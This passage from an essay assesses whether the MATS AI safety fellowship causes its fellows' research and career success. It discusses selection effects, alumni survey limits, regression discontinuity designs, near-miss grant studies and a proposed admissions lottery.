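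The type of project matters too. The steering and refusal projects both used models that anyone could download, built on published methods, and gave results quickly enough for the researchers to change their approach. A new fellowship with strong mentors and similar projects can reasonably take them as proof that its fellows could do notable work. A fellowship in law or policy has much less reason to do so. Neither kind of fellowship can use these projects to predict how many of its fellows will succeed.

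## What would have happened without the program

To know how much MATS achieves, we would need to know how its fellows would have done if it had turned them away. That is hard to find out because MATS tries hard to choose people who are likely to do well anyway.

### How selective MATS is

The refusal paper came from the winter 2023–24 cohort, which had 429 applicants. MATS accepted 15% of them for its research phase, and individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Neel Nanda, who supervised the paper, asked applicants to spend about ten hours working on a small open problem in interpretability. He admitted 30 people to about a month of online training, then chose 10 of them for the research phase, mainly based on a two-week research sprint. The pairs who got in continued their sprint projects, so he was choosing people who had already begun the kind of work that ends up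 in papers.

In that cohort, 40% of the people accepted had a perfect score on a general programming test, compared with 15% of applicants. MATS says it is this selective because it believes most of its impact comes from finding and developing the most promising applicants. It would rather turn away a strong participant than admit a weak one.

A program can look successful just because it selects strong applicants. If it admits 60 people who each have a 30% chance of writing a notable paper in the next year without any help, they will write 18 on average even if the program has no effect. If the 340 people it rejected each have a 5% chance, they will write 17 on average. The admitted group would then succeed at six times the rate of the rejected group because of selection alone.

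Now suppose the program does help, raising each fellow's chance of writing a notable paper from 30% to 40%. The fellows write 24, six of them because of the program. An outsider would struggle to tell this program from the useless one, since luck alone often changes the total by three or four.

### What fellows and mentors would have done instead

MATS asked the same cohort what they would most likely have been doing that winter if the program didn't exist. The most common answer, at 24%, was independent alignment research without a mentor. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, 13% would have done independent alignment research with a mentor, and 13% would have taken classes. If each person gave one answer, 37% expected to be doing independent alignment research anyway. (MATS describes the question in one place as allowing several answers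 and in another as asking for the best fit, so the sum may be too high.)

For that group, MATS probably changed how well or how quickly they worked more than whether they did alignment research at all. For the others, it may have changed their field, at least for the winter. But these are guesses about what would have happened without MATS. One fellow would have taken a research engineering job at an AI lab, but admitted this might not have been realistic. Another would have joined Astra, a similar fellowship that ran at the same time, so missing MATS might have made little difference.

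Ryan Kidd has proposed that the right comparison is a world without programs like MATS, where junior researchers would apply for funding and move to a research hub in the hope of finding a mentor. He also says that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers who can't find better options. If so, MATS could use them as a good comparison group, since they are similar to participants and their later careers would show what to expect without the program.

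The mentors had alternatives too. In MATS's survey of them, 74% said that mentoring took time from projects they were already pursuing, and some would have mentored in another program. A full estimate of what MATS adds to research would subtract the work its mentors gave up and add the value of what they learned. One mentor estimated that the program had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months, and thought this mattered more than the research their fellows produced.

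### What alumni say about their publications

MATS's best-known evidence on counterfactual impact comes from a 2024 survey of alumni of its first four programs, which 72 people (46%) answered. The survey covers the steering paper's cohort but not the refusal paper's.

In the headline result, 78% thought their publication would "possibly" or "probably" never have appeared without the program. But only 68% of respondents had published any alignment research during or after the program, so the 78% is presumably a share of that small group of about 49 people.

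| Alumni's answer about their publication | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| "Possibly" or "probably" would not have happened | 78% | 38 |
| Happened more than six months sooner | 10% | 5 |
| Happened one to six months sooner | 14% | 7 |
| Was of "much higher" quality | 8% | 4 |

Thirty-eight people is about half of those who replied and a quarter of all alumni. Some of those who didn't reply would no doubt have said the same, but people whose careers went well may be more willing to fill in a program's survey. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum, so the 78% mostly doesn't refer to papers like the flagship ones.

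"Possibly" and "probably" also mean very different things. "Possibly" might mean a 20% chance that the publication would not have happened without MATS, and "probably" a 75% chance. On those assumptions, if 30 of the 38 chose "possibly" and the other 8 chose "probably", MATS was responsible for about 12 of the publications. If the split was reversed, it was responsible for about 24. MATS reports only the combined figure, so readers can't tell which is closer.

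Even a perfect breakdown would rest on people's guesses about what would have happened without MATS. A fellow can accurately report that their mentor suggested the project, but they can't observe whether they would otherwise have found another mentor. They might also give MATS too much credit out of gratitude or too little out of pride. Specific answers are the most useful. For example, a founder of the research organisation Timaeus thought that something like its agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year.

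MATS also found that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, sees this as a warning sign, because people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. It could equally mean that these alumni valued the mentoring more than a salary. MATS cautions that alumni answer such questions already knowing how valuable the program turned out to be for them.

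### Seventeen programs without a comparison group

*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviewed the published results of 17 programs, including MATS, SPAR and the Anthropic Fellows program. None had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had specified its measures of success before a cohort began. Thomas-Walters describes MATS as one of the most transparent of the 17, so the gaps in its published evidence are typical of the field and in some respects smaller than usual.

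Even careful follow-up is hard to interpret without a comparison group. MATS tracked down 18 of the 36 fellows from the refusal paper's cohort who had stayed for the extension, about five months after it ended. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety and three were unemployed. If a third of the people MATS narrowly rejected were also working full-time on AI safety by then, the program looks effective, but if nearly two thirds were, MATS appears to have selected people who would probably have done this work anyway.

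An outside evaluation doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The organisers of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams, commissioned one from Arb Research, a firm whose directors had attended the camp. Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 past participants and found that 21 had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Excluding those who already had relevant research experience left eight who had plausibly changed course. In a separate survey, 4 of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal, or 4 of 249 people if none of those who didn't respond would have said so. The estimated share of participants whom the camp turned into safety researchers therefore ranges from under 2% to 21%, depending on the method. Holton and Yagudin settled on 5% to 10%, but they had no comparison group either.

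Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and does not claim that every one of them would have stayed out of the field otherwise. This is a fair answer, because an extra year of work by a good researcher is worth paying for even if they would have succeeded eventually. But the claim that MATS speeds people up is also counterfactual and needs the same kind of evidence. In the alumni survey, at most 24% said that MATS had sped up their publication, far fewer than said the publication might not have happened at all without MATS. Thomas-Walters pointed out that the time until someone's first job in the field is easy to observe, so aiming for speed makes it easier to compare fellows with rejected applicants.

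Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, MATS's main funder, had investigated the program's impact in detail several times but never published the results. The funder may therefore have better reasons for its confidence than those in the public evidence, but nobody else can check them or whether the investigations included a comparison group. He added that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis, which does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

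### Comparing applicants on either side of the threshold

Thomas-Walters proposes a method called regression discontinuity, which uses the fact that a program has to draw a line somewhere. The last person admitted and the first person rejected are usually about equally good, but only one of them gets the fellowship. The study would go roughly like this:

1. Line up past applicants by their admission scores and mark the threshold.
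2. Check that people just above and just below it had similar records when they applied.
3. Find out what each person was doing 18 months after the decision. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety as the main outcome and publications as a second one, since both are largely visible online.
4. Plot the outcomes against the scores, and fit one line to the rejected applicants and another to the admitted ones.
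5. Measure the gap between the two lines at the threshold.

Better applicants will tend to do better on both sides, which gives the lines their slope. Only the program should produce a sudden jump between them. In symbols, the effect is

$$\tau = \lim_{s \downarrow c} E[Y \mid S = s] \;-\; \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[Y \mid S = s]$$

where $S$ is an applicant's score, $c$ is the threshold, and $Y$ is 1 if the person works full-time on AI safety and 0 if not. The first term is the share expected to do so as scores approach the threshold from above, and the second is the share as they approach it from below. If these are 50% and 40%, admission raised a borderline applicant's chance by ten percentage points.

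The main practical difficulty is sample size. With 30 people on each side, the margin of error would be about 25 points either way, too large to detect a true effect of ten points. Detecting it reliably would take about 385 people on each side, even in a simple comparison without the fitted lines. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests pooling data from several programs, though it would then be impossible to tell them apart. MATS could also pool its own cohorts. An inconclusive result still wouldn't prove that the program doesn't work.

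MATS has no single threshold either. Kidd stresses that mentors choose the fellows, so an applicant rejected by one mentor may be accepted by another. This complicates the design, but a study could still compare the last person admitted to each stream with the highest-ranked applicant who got no offer from any stream, then combine the results. But it would measure MATS against whatever the near-miss applicants did next. If many of them joined Astra or another fellowship, a small gap might mean that fellowships are interchangeable rather than useless.

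A commenter on the proposal worried that a program could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result was flattering. Announcing the method and the choice of outcomes in advance would help, as would having someone record the outcomes without knowing who was admitted. Thomas-Walters adds that programs would need past applicants' consent, or another sound legal basis, to use their data this way.

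### What near-miss studies of science grants have found

Researchers have applied this method to early-career science grants. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch program that gives €250,000 grants to people who have recently finished a PhD. Review committees rank the applicants, and everyone above a strict cutoff gets the money. The study compared applicants ranked one or two places above the cutoff with those ranked one or two places below it.

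Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a midcareer grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers, and 28% became full professors, compared with 19%. But Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the cutoff. The grant advanced people's careers without measurably improving their research, perhaps because later reviewers took the first award as a sign of quality.

If MATS works the same way, a near-miss study could find a large effect on jobs and none on papers. That difference matters because the argument from flagship papers is about research. The Dutch result doesn't predict that MATS has no effect on papers, since a grant for an independent scientist differs from close supervision for a newcomer. But it does suggest that a study of MATS should measure both jobs and papers.

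Part of the Dutch gap arose because only 40% of the losing applicants later applied for a midcareer grant, compared with 59% of the winners. A near-miss study compares admitted applicants with rejected ones, and rejection can itself do harm. If rejection by MATS discouraged someone from staying in the field, the program would look more effective, even though that person might have been better off if MATS had never existed.

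Later evidence points to a smaller effect. In *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) announced a replication covering 14 funding programs across several funders and countries. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won early grants later won another, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among applicants close to the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, with roughly a 9% chance that the true difference was zero or negative. Most of the gap between winners and losers therefore seems to have come from differences between the applicants themselves. Comparing MATS fellows with all rejected applicants could exaggerate the program's effect just as badly.

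### Do the strongest applicants gain the most?

A threshold study measures the effect on borderline applicants, but MATS believes that most of its value comes from the best ones. A commenter from ML4Good, which runs training courses in AI safety, made the same objection. The commenter estimated that the top three people in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and a threshold study would never compare those three with anyone.

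Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to find a safety job without help, so a program may make the most difference for marginal applicants. Kidd thinks that if the best applicants had anywhere better to go, they would presumably go there, since MATS pays modestly and carries less prestige than a full-time offer. Their choice of MATS shows that they expected it to be better than the alternatives, but not how much better.

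Both sides could be partly right. Suppose a brilliant applicant's career in the field would be worth 100 units, and they have a 90% chance of having it without MATS. If MATS raises that to 95%, it adds five units. A borderline applicant's career would be worth ten units, and MATS doubles their chance from 20% to 40%, which adds two. The borderline applicant gains far more personally, but the field gains more from the brilliant one. If the brilliant applicant's chance were already 99%, MATS could add at most one unit, and the field would gain more from the borderline applicant. The dispute therefore depends on how good the best applicants' alternatives are. They can be quite good, as they were for Andy Arditi, who already had a refusal project and an outside grant.

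It also matters whether anyone can pick out the best applicants in advance. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers. The two who later did best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If that is typical, some future top researchers are near the threshold after all, and a near-miss study would include a few of them.

### The case for and against a lottery

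A randomised trial would also include the strongest applicants. MATS could choose 200 people it would gladly admit, admit 100 of them by lottery, and follow both groups. Any large difference between the groups would then probably be due to the program rather than chance.

Kidd thinks the drawbacks are too serious. He expects transformative AI within a few years, so every cohort matters, and even slightly worse fellows could waste the best mentors' time. Those mentors are volunteers who want to work only with the strongest people, and MATS can't make them accept anyone else. He also notes that the program's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

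These are serious objections to a full lottery, though they assume that mentors can tell the best applicants from the very good ones. A mentor who can't decide between two people for the last place would lose little by tossing a coin. That would make a near-miss study cleaner, but the study still wouldn't show how the program affects the top applicants. As Thomas-Walters pointed out, urgency is no argument against studying past applicants, since researchers can already look up the outcomes of earlier cohorts without any change to admissions.

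### When selection is itself useful

Selection can also be a benefit of the program, because employers need to find good researchers and a program that has already sifted hundreds of applicants saves them work. MATS adds that senior researchers who mentor can hire fellows they have watched work for up to six and a half months, which reveals far more than an interview. Thomas-Walters accepts that this is a real service, even if all the fellows would have found jobs anyway. He suggests measuring it by asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

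When a fellow gets a job, the field gains only if the post would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone less able, and no study of applicants can show whether that is the case. Near the threshold, having MATS on a CV might decide which of two equally good people gets hired. A regression discontinuity study would count that as a success for MATS, even though the employer would have done just as well with the other candidate. To find out how often this happens, Thomas-Walters suggests asking employers, when they hire a fellow, who else was in the final set and what they would have done if the fellow had not applied.
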